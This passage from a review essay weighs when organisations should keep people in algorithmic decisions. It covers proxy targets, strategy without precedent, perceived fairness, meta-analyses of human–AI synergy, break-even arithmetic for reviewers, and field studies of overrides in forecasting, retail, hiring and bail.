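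The evidence mostly supports her. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version with a new target, a combination of cost and health. This change reduced the bias by 84%, measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. In the original process, patients with fairly high scores went to their own doctors, who could recommend them for the programme, but this case-by-case review corrected only a small part of the bias.

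This reply has limits. An organisation can correct a target only if somebody has recorded a better one. Hospitals have records of chronic conditions, but an employer may have no record of which employees helped their colleagues or spoke up about a safety problem. A good target can also become worse with use. Jemielniak cites the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. If supervisors' ratings become the target for a hiring model, for example, supervisors may start rating people with the model in mind.

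People use proxies too. A recruiter may treat a famous university as a sign of ability without writing this down, so an auditor has nothing to inspect. The health-care example therefore supports human judgement about what to predict, and regular checks on that choice, much more than it supports human judgement about each patient.

### Decisions without a past

Some decisions have no suitable target for an algorithm to predict because nobody has made a similar decision before. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that prediction from past data cannot replace human reasoning about causes in such cases.

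Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the American scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that people would not fly either. Other eminent scientists thought it impossible, and inventors kept crashing. Anyone who believed only what this evidence supported would have given up. The Wright brothers instead asked why the earlier machines had failed. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to test different wings. Their measurements showed that the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal had overestimated lift, and they flew in 1903.

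Felin and Holweg use the term "data-belief asymmetry" for a belief that goes beyond the available evidence. Someone with a theory about what causes something can work out which experiment to try, and the experiment produces new data. Felin and Holweg argue that a system that only extrapolates from existing records cannot do this.

They admit that they chose a case where the stubborn people turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or ahead of its time. This is a serious problem for an organisation that wants to act on the argument, because managers with brilliant theories and managers with bad ones may sound equally confident. The Wright brothers' advantage was that they tested their theory cheaply before risking their lives on it. A manager's theory deserves more trust if she can say what result would prove it wrong.

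Felin and Holweg also accept that prediction works well for routine, repeated decisions. Choosing 50 people to interview from 1,000 applicants for an existing job is one such decision. But if a firm creates a job that nobody has done before, there are no past employees in that job to train a model on. A manager can reason about what the work will demand, set applicants a trial task based on that, and see who does well. After a few years, the firm may have enough data for a model.

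### What language models change

Felin and Holweg described language models as systems that learn statistical patterns from text and predict the next word, and said that such systems do not reason and cannot solve new problems. That description fits the models of early 2024 better than current ones, which developers also train by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and connect to tools that can run tests. Their claim about reasoning and new problems is now hard to defend in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check each attempt. It is more plausible for business strategy, where a firm may wait years for a result and never learn what the alternative would have produced.

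Felin restated the argument at a conference debate in August 2025, and the participants' essays appeared as *Can AI Do Strategy?* by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026). He asks the reader to imagine a language model trained in 1633 on all the scientific writing available at the time. Its output would be that Galileo was wrong to claim that the earth moves round the sun, because nearly all its training texts contradicted him. Researchers at the University of Zurich have made a similar test possible by training models called Ranke-4B only on texts from before set cut-off dates, the earliest of which is 1913. Such a model can be tested on a later discovery because the answer is not in its training data. This is a good way to test the argument, but a failure by these models would not show that today's leading models would also fail, since those are much larger and trained differently.

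Felipe Csaszar, a strategy scholar at the University of Michigan, gave the opposing view in the same debate. He points out that people, too, learn only from past experience. He imagines a system of several models, rather than a chief executive asking a chatbot for the firm's next move. One model would propose a plan, another would criticise it, and others would simulate competitors and customers, while the system searched through a huge number of alternatives. Chess programs became better than people in a similar way, by combining a fairly rough judgement of each position with an enormous search.

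Csaszar's evidence is a 2024 study in which experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model more highly, on average, than plans entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. This shows that a model can write a plan investors like, but not that the plan would make money. Felin could reply that a system trained on past text should be good at imitating plans investors liked before.

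The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Csaszar says the main obstacle is that strategy lacks a clear signal of success, and he would keep human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak. Felin and Holweg would give routine decisions to algorithms. The introductory essay to the journal's special issue, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, predicts that organisations will first delegate strategic work where they can measure performance, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. An organisation deciding what to keep for people could therefore start by asking how often it makes a decision and how soon it learns whether it was right.

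### Do organisations question their own goals?

Jemielniak makes a broader argument, which covers ordinary decisions as well as rare ones. He argues that organisations often discover what they want only while deciding, so a good decision requires people to notice when the usual categories don't fit, restate the problem, and ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. He calls the ability to examine one's own premises "reflexive judgement", and thinks that algorithms weaken it because precise answers discourage questions. In his view, AI can therefore make an organisation's decisions less rational even as predictions improve.

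Przegalinska objects that he compares real algorithms with idealised people, when human organisations also ignore warnings and pursue bad goals. One of her examples is Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which traced how an organisation's routines and culture kept people from recognising that something was going wrong. She argues that the fair comparison is between an organisation that uses algorithms and one that relies on people alone, and that the evidence is mixed on which is better at questioning itself.

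Her objection is strong, because Jemielniak supports a general claim with a series of failures and does not show that human organisations fail less often. AlgoCo, the clothing retailer, is even a counterexample, because its staff began to question how the firm had divided the buying only after they started using the model. Using the model exposed a questionable premise, but people still had to decide whether to give it up.

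### What the person judged is owed

The arguments about private information, targets and new situations are about making better decisions. But a rejected applicant may have a complaint even if the firm made the best decision. She may want to know why it rejected her, to correct a mistake, and to deal with somebody who takes responsibility. Legal scholars also connect human intervention with dignity, the idea that a person is more than the data an organisation holds about her. European data protection law gives these claims some legal force.

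One kind of explanation is a counterfactual, which describes what would have changed the result, such as two more years of experience. Another is a justification, which gives the rule the organisation applied and the reason the facts of the case fell under it. A counterfactual may satisfy someone who wants a loan, because it shows her what to do next, but someone accused of breaking a rule will probably want a justification.

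Jemielniak thinks algorithmic decisions are harder to contest because a score looks like a measurement, while a person's reasons look like an argument one can answer. Przegalinska cites legal and technical scholars who argue nearly the opposite, that people can examine and challenge a formal system's logic. They can both be right, because a published checklist is easier to challenge than a recruiter's impression, but a secret model is not. A recruiter can also give a polite reason that has little to do with why she rejected someone.

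The best argument for automation is that a firm can offer explanations and appeals without having a person make the first decision. The firm could let software reject 930 applicants, send each of them the main reasons, and have a recruiter reconsider any case on request. This would cost much less than reading every application. But the recruiter would not review the cases of people who don't appeal because they lack time or confidence, or don't realise that something went wrong.

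Dignity is harder to provide through an appeal. If it is disrespectful to reject someone without anybody considering her case, a later review does not fully make up for it. But inconsistent treatment can also be disrespectful. A defendant who stays in jail because he came before a strict judge instead of a lenient one might prefer a consistent formula. Researchers can find out how people feel about the alternatives, but no experiment can settle how to weigh these two complaints.

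### How affected people see human involvement

Most research on this question has compared decisions made entirely by people with decisions made entirely by algorithms, and participants have usually thought the human decisions fairer. Few organisations now choose between those extremes. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) compared full automation with decisions made by a person on an algorithm's advice.

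The study was based on a system that Amsterdam had planned, but not put into use, for investigating reports of illegal holiday rentals. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rented out their own homes. Most were optimistic about the technology and thought it could sort through reports efficiently, but many wanted a civil servant to catch its errors and listen to the owner's side. One wanted to talk to "someone that can understand what I'm afraid of".

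Yurrita and colleagues then gave each of 223 online participants one of eight versions of a scenario. In half of the versions, the system sent a warning letter to the property owner by itself. In the others, it flagged the property to a civil servant, who evaluated the output and decided whether to send the letter. The versions also differed in whether the system used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether its data came from public registers or cameras.

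Participants rated the combination of person and algorithm as more able, benevolent and honest than the algorithm alone, and rated the process as about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect on its own. Higher ratings for ability and honesty were associated with higher ratings for fairness, but benevolence made no significant difference once the researchers took the other two into account. On average, participants did not rate either arrangement as benevolent. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average benevolence rating was −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without.

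Earlier studies of such combinations mostly found little or no difference. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this may be because in those studies a person usually supervised a system that made the decisions, whereas the civil servant in their study made the decision with the system's advice. If so, having a person supervise the system may do little to make a process seem fair. However, they did not test this directly, and they also measured people's opinions differently from the earlier studies.

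None of these results shows that human involvement made a decision fairer. The fairness of a process depends on how it treats people, for example whether it wrongly accuses some groups more often than others, and not on how fair they think it is. Participants in the Amsterdam scenario did not know how often the civil servant corrected the system, so they might have given the same high ratings to one who approved every warning without reading it. An organisation could therefore make its process look fairer by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. Perceptions still matter because people who distrust a process may refuse to cooperate with it, but assessing whether the process is fair still requires counting who was wrongly accused.

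There is less evidence about workers. *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) uses an economic experiment to compare management by a person, by an algorithm, and by an algorithm with human oversight. The comparison is relevant to digital labour platforms, which use algorithms to allocate tasks and evaluate workers. The findings are preliminary and come from a controlled setting, but they indicate that adding oversight to algorithmic management can increase workers' trust and also improve the decisions. Measuring both is useful because trust alone could be misplaced.

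Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight focuses on the wrong person. Researchers usually ask whether a judge, doctor, caseworker or recruiter exercises sound judgement with an algorithm's help. Ji thinks they should also ask whether the person subject to that judgement can understand, question and influence it. Even research on recourse, meaning how people can reverse an unfavourable decision, usually takes the institution's categories as given, so a rejected applicant learns how to get a higher score but not how to dispute what the score measures.

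Ji makes a philosophical argument and does not test whether giving affected people more influence would improve their lives. But Ji identifies a practical weakness in designs that rely only on a reviewer, which is that the person judged often has information the reviewer lacks. A property owner knows that the visitors with suitcases were her cousins, and an applicant knows that the software misread the date on his licence. If they cannot say so, even a conscientious reviewer may reach the same wrong conclusion as the algorithm from the same incomplete file.

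### A place where people want to work

The choice also affects the people who decide. Phanish Puranam, who studies organisation design at the business school INSEAD, argues in INSEAD Knowledge's *Organisations in the Age of Algorithms* that organisations have two purposes. They achieve goals that no individual could achieve alone, and they are the "natural habitat" of a species that evolved to live in groups. A successful organisation must therefore meet its goals and be a place that people find attractive. He says people look for autonomy, connection with others and a sense of competence at work, as well as pay.

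Algorithms can improve an organisation's results while taking these things away. Puranam warns that people could become "human sub-routines in an organisational algorithm", closely monitored and dealing with each other mainly through technology. He thinks this would also be bad for business, because organisations will still need some people with skills he expects to be scarce, such as leadership and working out what the problem is. Firms will have to compete for these people, who can leave if the work is unpleasant.

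His prediction about scarce skills is the weakest part of the argument, because it depends on what future systems will be unable to do. He partly makes up for this by adding that organisations will also keep people for accountability and legitimacy. But someone whose only job is to be accountable for an algorithm's decisions would have little of the autonomy he thinks people want.

An attractive job also doesn't require a person to make every decision. A recruiter might be glad to avoid 83 hours of reading applications if she could spend some of that time talking to candidates and questioning the model's criteria. She would probably be less happy to spend it clicking "confirm". AlgoCo's buyers showed little resistance to a tool that left them in charge of their own plans. The proposal to take away their individual targets was harder for them to accept.

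## Do people and algorithms decide better together?

Most organisations that adopt an algorithm keep a person in the process and hope that the two will do better together than either would alone. Augmentation means that a person working with an algorithm performs better than the person alone, and synergy means that the pair also performs better than the algorithm alone. There is much more support for augmentation than for synergy. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time by herself and 80% of the time with advice from software that is right 85% of the time by itself. The software augments the doctor, but there is no synergy, because patients would get more accurate diagnoses from the software alone.

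Augmentation is still the right measure if the hospital is not allowed to let software diagnose anyone by itself, because the choice is then between 70% and 80%. Synergy matters when full automation is an option.

### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers found in the search, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each effect size compares the pair with people or AI working alone. The paper uses Hedges' g to put tasks as different as classifying images and predicting house prices on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores),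 with a correction for small samples.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. However, the pair did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on the task and on whether the person or the AI was stronger.

| Experiments | Pair against the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
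|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Hiring, lending and diagnosis mostly involve choosing among set options, where people and algorithms together did worse. The gain for creative work is estimated from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. The loss may also depend on when the studies were done. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss when Vaccaro and colleagues analysed them separately.

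In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mainly concern people who review AI output. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that all the experiments took place in a laboratory or online, and that the median number of cases per participant was 30. The evidence therefore doesn't cover people with long practice, such as a loan officer who has worked with the same score for five years. The figure of 0.64 may also be too high, because the 2024 analysis found signs that studies were more likely to be published if AI had helped people. It found no such signs for synergy.

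### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate why it matters whether people or the AI are better at a task with experiments from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). When online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Workers who had the AI's help would have done better to accept its every output. When workers identified birds in photographs, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%.

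Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but two tasks with about 25 people in each group cannot establish it. In a third task, which used satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without help, and the AI made no significant difference.

The experiment's set-up also limits how far these figures apply elsewhere. Cabrera and colleagues simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but on only three of ten cases from types they had chosen as its weak spots. They told participants it was 90% accurate. The joint scores of 69% and 90% appear to come from groups who also saw a warning on each of the ten weak-spot cases, for example that the AI was only 20% accurate for that type. Few reviewers at work know this much about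 where their system fails.

Even so, the hotel-review group made poor use of the warnings. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right about a type of review only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who reversed all ten flagged outputs and accepted the other 20 would have been right on 26 of 30 reviews, or 87%. The participants' improvement came mainly from the ordinary reviews, where they accepted more of the AI's correct outputs. The warnings did help with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's prediction did worse on these birds than people with no AI, but people who also saw the warning did no worse than those without AI.

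### The same question for generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* in October that covers only generative AI, such as language models and image generators. It includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53), and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

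The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, about 9% of the total, because few of the researchers had tested the AI alone. It does not show that the problem has become worse since 2024, because the two confidence intervals overlap and the loss shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments. The update adds evidence of a loss from a different and more recent set of studies.

The update is less encouraging than the 2024 analysis in one respect. In 2024, people and AI together outperformed people alone even when people were stronger than the AI. That counts as synergy, because the pair did better than either alone. In the update, the pair was well ahead of people alone only when the AI was stronger, so the best result of 2024 has not clearly recurred with generative AI.

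The update also found more augmentation and more synergy when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, and their effect (g = 0.22) could easily have been zero. The newer finding is more substantial but still exploratory, because the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Tasks that are easy to divide may also differ from other tasks in ways that affect the result.

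The update is an example of algorithm-centred design. AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT models searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, kept 2,403 based on their titles and abstracts, chose 420 based on the full texts, and extracted the numbers. The system repeats this process on a schedule as new papers appear. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. An agent built on a different company's model, Claude Fable 5.1, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full-text review, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

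These checks give more assurance about the numbers the agents extracted than about whether the agents missed any papers. The researchers acknowledge that models from different companies can make similar mistakes. The update also leaves out preprints and unpublished studies. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used older models than the ones that did the screening.

### How good does a reviewer have to be?

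An average over hundreds of experiments can't tell a bank whether its own reviewers help. For a yes-or-no decision, the bank can work this out from three numbers. Let *a* be the share of cases the algorithm gets right, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer reverses, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she reverses. She leaves a(1 − f) of all cases correct and corrects another (1 − a)h:

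joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

This is greater than *a*, the algorithm's accuracy without her, only if

(1 − a)h > af

The left side is the errors she removes and the right side is the errors she introduces. Suppose the algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but reverses 5% of its correct outputs. She then fixes 40 of the 100 errors and makes 45 of the 900 correct outputs wrong. Joint accuracy is 89.5%, compared with 90% for the algorithm alone.

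As the algorithm improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to find and more correct outputs that she could wrongly change. In the table, the reviewer stays the same and only the algorithm changes.

| Algorithm alone (a) | With this reviewer (h = 40%, f = 5%) | Highest f without a loss (h = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.5% | 17.1% |
| 80% | 84.0% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 4.4% |
| 99% | 94.5% | 0.4% |

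With the 99% algorithm, she can reverse about four of its 990 correct outputs before she does more harm than good. Even a reviewer who caught every error could reverse no more than about 1% of the correct outputs without lowering accuracy. If an organisation buys a better algorithm and keeps the same review process, a reviewer who used to raise accuracy may therefore lower it.

This arithmetic may also explain the losses in experiments where the AI was stronger. With a strong AI, even a modest rate of needless overrides is enough to cause a loss, so the losses could have occurred even if participants were not especially bad at judging when to trust it.

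The calculation applies to decisions with two possible answers. If there are more, changing a wrong output may produce a different wrong answer, so *h* should count only the errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. The organisation also has to learn the correct answer in a fair sample of cases, which a bank's ordinary records don't provide because of the selective labels problem.

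### Two groups of doctors

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive an equivalent condition in a more general framework. Synergy also requires the pair to outperform the person alone, so they add a corresponding condition that, by following the algorithm, the person must correct more of her own errors than she introduces by abandoning correct judgements. If she always keeps an answer that she and the algorithm agree on, synergy depends entirely on how she resolves their disagreements.

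They test the conditions on seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and then made a final decision. The published counts are enough to calculate *a*, *h* and *f* for real clinicians.

| | Knee MRI scans | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone (a) | 80% | 73% |
| AI errors the clinicians reversed (h) | 66% | 42% |
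| Correct outputs the clinicians reversed (f) | 20% | 5.5% |
| Final decisions | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists who read the knee scans caught a much larger share of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but their results were worse than the AI's because they corrected 203 errors and rejected 249 correct outputs. The endoscopists corrected 1,199 errors and rejected 424 correct outputs. Measuring only the share of errors caught would make the radiologists look like the better reviewers. The radiologists' accuracy still rose from 76% to 77% with the AI, so this is augmentation without synergy.

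Synergy appeared in three of the seven sets. In all three, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI before they saw its output. The largest gain was in reading spinal X-rays, where clinicians and AI were each right just under 80% of the time, but the final decisions were right 88% of the time.

Campagner and colleagues interpret the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee-scan data fit this interpretation poorly. When the radiologists' first diagnosis was right and the AI disagreed, they kept their diagnosis in 202 of 223 cases. Most of the damage came from 238 cases where their first diagnosis was wrong, the AI was right, and they did not change it.

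### When there is little to gain

Some pairs of a person and an algorithm fail to improve decisions even though the reviewer resolves disagreements sensibly. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) distinguishes pairs that don't achieve their potential gain from those that had no potential to gain. That potential depends on how much the person and the algorithm differ in accuracy and on whether they make the same mistakes.

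Suppose an algorithm is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a person is right in 80. If she is also wrong in all ten cases the algorithm gets wrong, she cannot correct any of its errors. If their errors are unrelated, she will be right in about eight of those ten cases, but wrong in about 18 of the 90 the algorithm gets right. They will then disagree in about 26 cases. Always following the algorithm gives 90 correct decisions, and always following her gives 80. Choosing correctly in every disagreement would give 98, but she would have to recognise the eight in which she is right.

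To check how well a person uses an algorithm's output, an organisation can record her judgement before she sees the output, combine the two with a formula, and compare the result with her final decisions. If the formula is more accurate than either her first judgement or the algorithm alone, but her final decisions are not, she is missing a potential gain. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), combining independent judgements was more accurate than showing people AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, but it did worse on hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time.

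Language models may add less to human judgement than their accuracy suggests. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's errors with those of language models on forecasting and social science questions. The errors were positively correlated, meaning that models tended to err in the same direction as people. Telling a model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

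Their mathematical analysis shows why this matters to a forecaster who does not know how reliable a model is. If the model's errors are unrelated or opposite to her own, and she can assume it has at least some minimum connection with the truth, she can adjust her forecast slightly towards its new information and be sure of improving on average. If the errors are positively correlated, she can be sure of a benefit only when the model is good enough, or her own judgement poor enough, to make up for the overlap. The difficulty comes from her uncertainty, since she could benefit from any new information the model provided if she knew exactly how its errors related to her own.

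### Do explanations help?

Many designers hope that explaining an output will help the reviewer decide whether to accept it. Under the break-even condition, an explanation is useful if it helps her tell the algorithm's errors from its correct outputs. If it makes every output more convincing, she will reverse fewer correct outputs but also fewer errors.

The two meta-analyses appear to disagree about explanations. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to augmentation or synergy, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give these features less attention. In the 2026 update, they found more augmentation when the AI provided an explanation, but they do not report the same for synergy.

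This could be a real difference between older systems and generative AI, which can explain itself in ordinary language. But an explanation could also increase augmentation without improving anyone's judgement. If the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that persuades her to accept more of its outputs will bring her accuracy closer to the AI's, but not above it. The update cannot show which of these is happening, because it compares different experiments, and the ones with explanations may differ in other ways.

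Berger and colleagues offer a reason for the disappointing average in the 2024 data. They separated experiments that told participants the right answer after their decisions from experiments that did not. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, the person and algorithm together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants got both, g was 0.30. This pattern makes sense because people who learn the right answers can work out which explanations tend to accompany errors.

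This is not yet strong evidence, however. The positive estimate has an interval of −0.18 to 0.48 and comes from 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for the negative one. Only ten of the 74 papers included any feedback, and none of them assigned it at random. Feedback would also be hard to provide in many organisations. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days, but a lender may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults.

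Experiments from 2026 give little support to the idea that explanations alone improve people's decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's prediction and then an explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy went from 65% to 62%, and the study found no significant difference between the two situations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the participants who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations from a language model and lower with explanations designed to persuade.

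Explanations seem worth adding when they give people useful information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies and found that explanations reliably improved people's accuracy in spotting deceptive texts. They did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained hardly any useful information that was new to them. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. A list of the factors behind a score may add little for a loan officer who has already read the file, but a note that the model was trained on data from few self-employed applicants could give her a good reason to change her decision.

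### Which errors, and at what cost?

The break-even condition gives every error equal weight, but organisations seldom do. Suppose the algorithm with 90% accuracy screens patients for cancer. The reviewer corrects 40 errors, all of them missed tumours, and introduces 45 by sending healthy people for another scan. Accuracy falls by half a percentage point, yet most hospitals would want to keep her. If she instead corrected 40 false alarms and dismissed 45 real tumours, accuracy would fall by the same amount, but the harm would be far greater.

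The condition can take this into account. If C is the average cost of the errors she corrects and K the average cost of the errors she introduces, her review is worthwhile when

(1 − a)hC > afK

before counting her time. If a missed tumour is ten times as costly as an unnecessary scan, the first reviewer prevents 400 units of harm and causes 45. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about diagnosis and bail. They think it may be worth keeping people in such decisions, even if AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, provided the people reduce the number of rare but very harmful errors. An organisation that uses this argument should check that its reviewers really do catch those errors. A reviewer who catches 40% of all errors may catch far fewer of the worst ones.

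Some reasons for keeping a reviewer, such as an applicant's claim to a hearing, have nothing to do with errors. A bank that keeps a reviewer for such reasons can still use the calculation to see how much accuracy it gives up. In the example with 90% accuracy, the bank makes five more wrong decisions in every 1,000.

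## Do experienced staff override the right cases?

Recruiters and judges have far more practice than participants in laboratory experiments and are often accountable for the results, so they might override an algorithm more wisely. To check this in the field, researchers need a way to tell good overrides from bad ones. This is easiest when the right answer is known later, as with a sales forecast. It is much harder when the decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. For example, nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

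### Raising and lowering sales forecasts

Firms that make or distribute goods often forecast demand in two steps. Software first extrapolates each product's past sales, usually with a simple statistical method, and a demand planner then adjusts the result. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues explain in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006) that planners do this to account for market intelligence about exceptional circumstances. For instance, a planner may know that a supermarket chain will promote the product next month. After the month ends, the firm can compare both forecasts with actual sales.

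An adjustment helps only if it goes in the right direction and is not too large. Suppose the software forecasts 1,000 units and the firm sells 1,100. Raising the forecast to 1,050 halves the error, raising it to 1,200 leaves the error at 100, and raising it any further makes the forecast worse. If the software is wrong by an amount *e*, an adjustment in the right direction improves the forecast as long as it is smaller than 2*e*. A very small adjustment in the right direction is safe but achieves little. Adding ten units in this example removes only a tenth of the error and still takes up the planner's time.

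*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies and found that planners adjusted them excessively. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones. Planners also got the direction wrong more often when they raised a forecast, which suggests a general bias towards optimism.

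One plausible explanation is that planners need a stronger reason to lower a forecast than to raise one. A planner may lower a forecast after hearing that a large customer is leaving, but raise one because the sales team is hopeful. Because the bias was systematic, Fildes and colleagues could build statistical models to correct for it. A firm can therefore use planners' knowledge while correcting the bias in their forecasts.

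### Merchants and car parts

A more accurate forecast doesn't always increase profit. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured profit directly in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, a study of a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. For each product, they randomly divided the stores so they could compare the same product with and without the merchants' discretion. Random assignment is the most reliable way to judge overrides because it keeps merchants' habits, such as stepping in only when a product is in trouble, from distorting the result.

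The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised profits for products whose sales were still growing but lowered them for mature and declining products.

This pattern makes sense if the tool relies on past sales. A growing product has a short sales history, which is a poor guide to its future sales, and a merchant may know which new cars are becoming popular and when their parts will start to wear out. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales history probably already reflects most of what she knows. The average loss is a poor reason to end all overrides at this retailer, since doing so would also end the profitable ones.

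### Hiring against a job test

Recruiters seem to have more private information than merchants, because they read applications and interview people. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and reactions to situations at work. An algorithm then rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The test's provider had built it by matching earlier answers with later job performance. The firms showed recruiters the rating and encouraged them to use it, but let them hire whomever they preferred.

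The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Early departures were a serious problem for the firms, since the first few weeks were paid training and half of the workers left within 99 days. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which allowed Hoffman and colleagues to estimate its effect. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

They then asked whether recruiters improved on the test when they went against it. They counted an exception each time a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a green or yellow one did. To compare recruiters who had different applicants to choose from, they divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible:

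exception rate = [Y × g + R × (g + y)] ÷ maximum possible exceptions

Here Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants left unhired. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the recruiter hires three greens and one yellow. She has hired one yellow ahead of seven unhired greens, which counts as seven exceptions. If she had hired four yellows, she would have made 40 exceptions, so her exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

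Hoffman and colleagues compared recruiters at the same location and found that those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If recruiters made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better hires. The recruiters might have been trading some length of service for better work, but the researchers found no sign of this in the firms that recorded output per hour.

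The study did not assign exceptions at random. It also recorded hires but not job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined an offer would appear to have overridden the test. Comparisons within one location, with controls for local unemployment, reduce this problem but don't remove it. The result also concerns recruiters' habits, so it doesn't rule out that many individual exceptions were good. It does suggest that recruiters were overconfident in their exceptions overall, or were serving their own preferences.

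These recruiters probably did not manage their hires day to day, so some may never have learned which of the people they hired as exceptions left after a month.

### Bail judges and a simple points system

The New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm they had never used. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in another large US city, in the mid-Atlantic region, who saw an algorithm's recommendation in every case. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

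The algorithm added up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest and number of past convictions. It produced one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may be more lenient without being worse at predicting. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of those 80 miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, and there were only 11 such incidents, the three extra incidents would be due to her overrides and not her leniency, because both released the same number of people.

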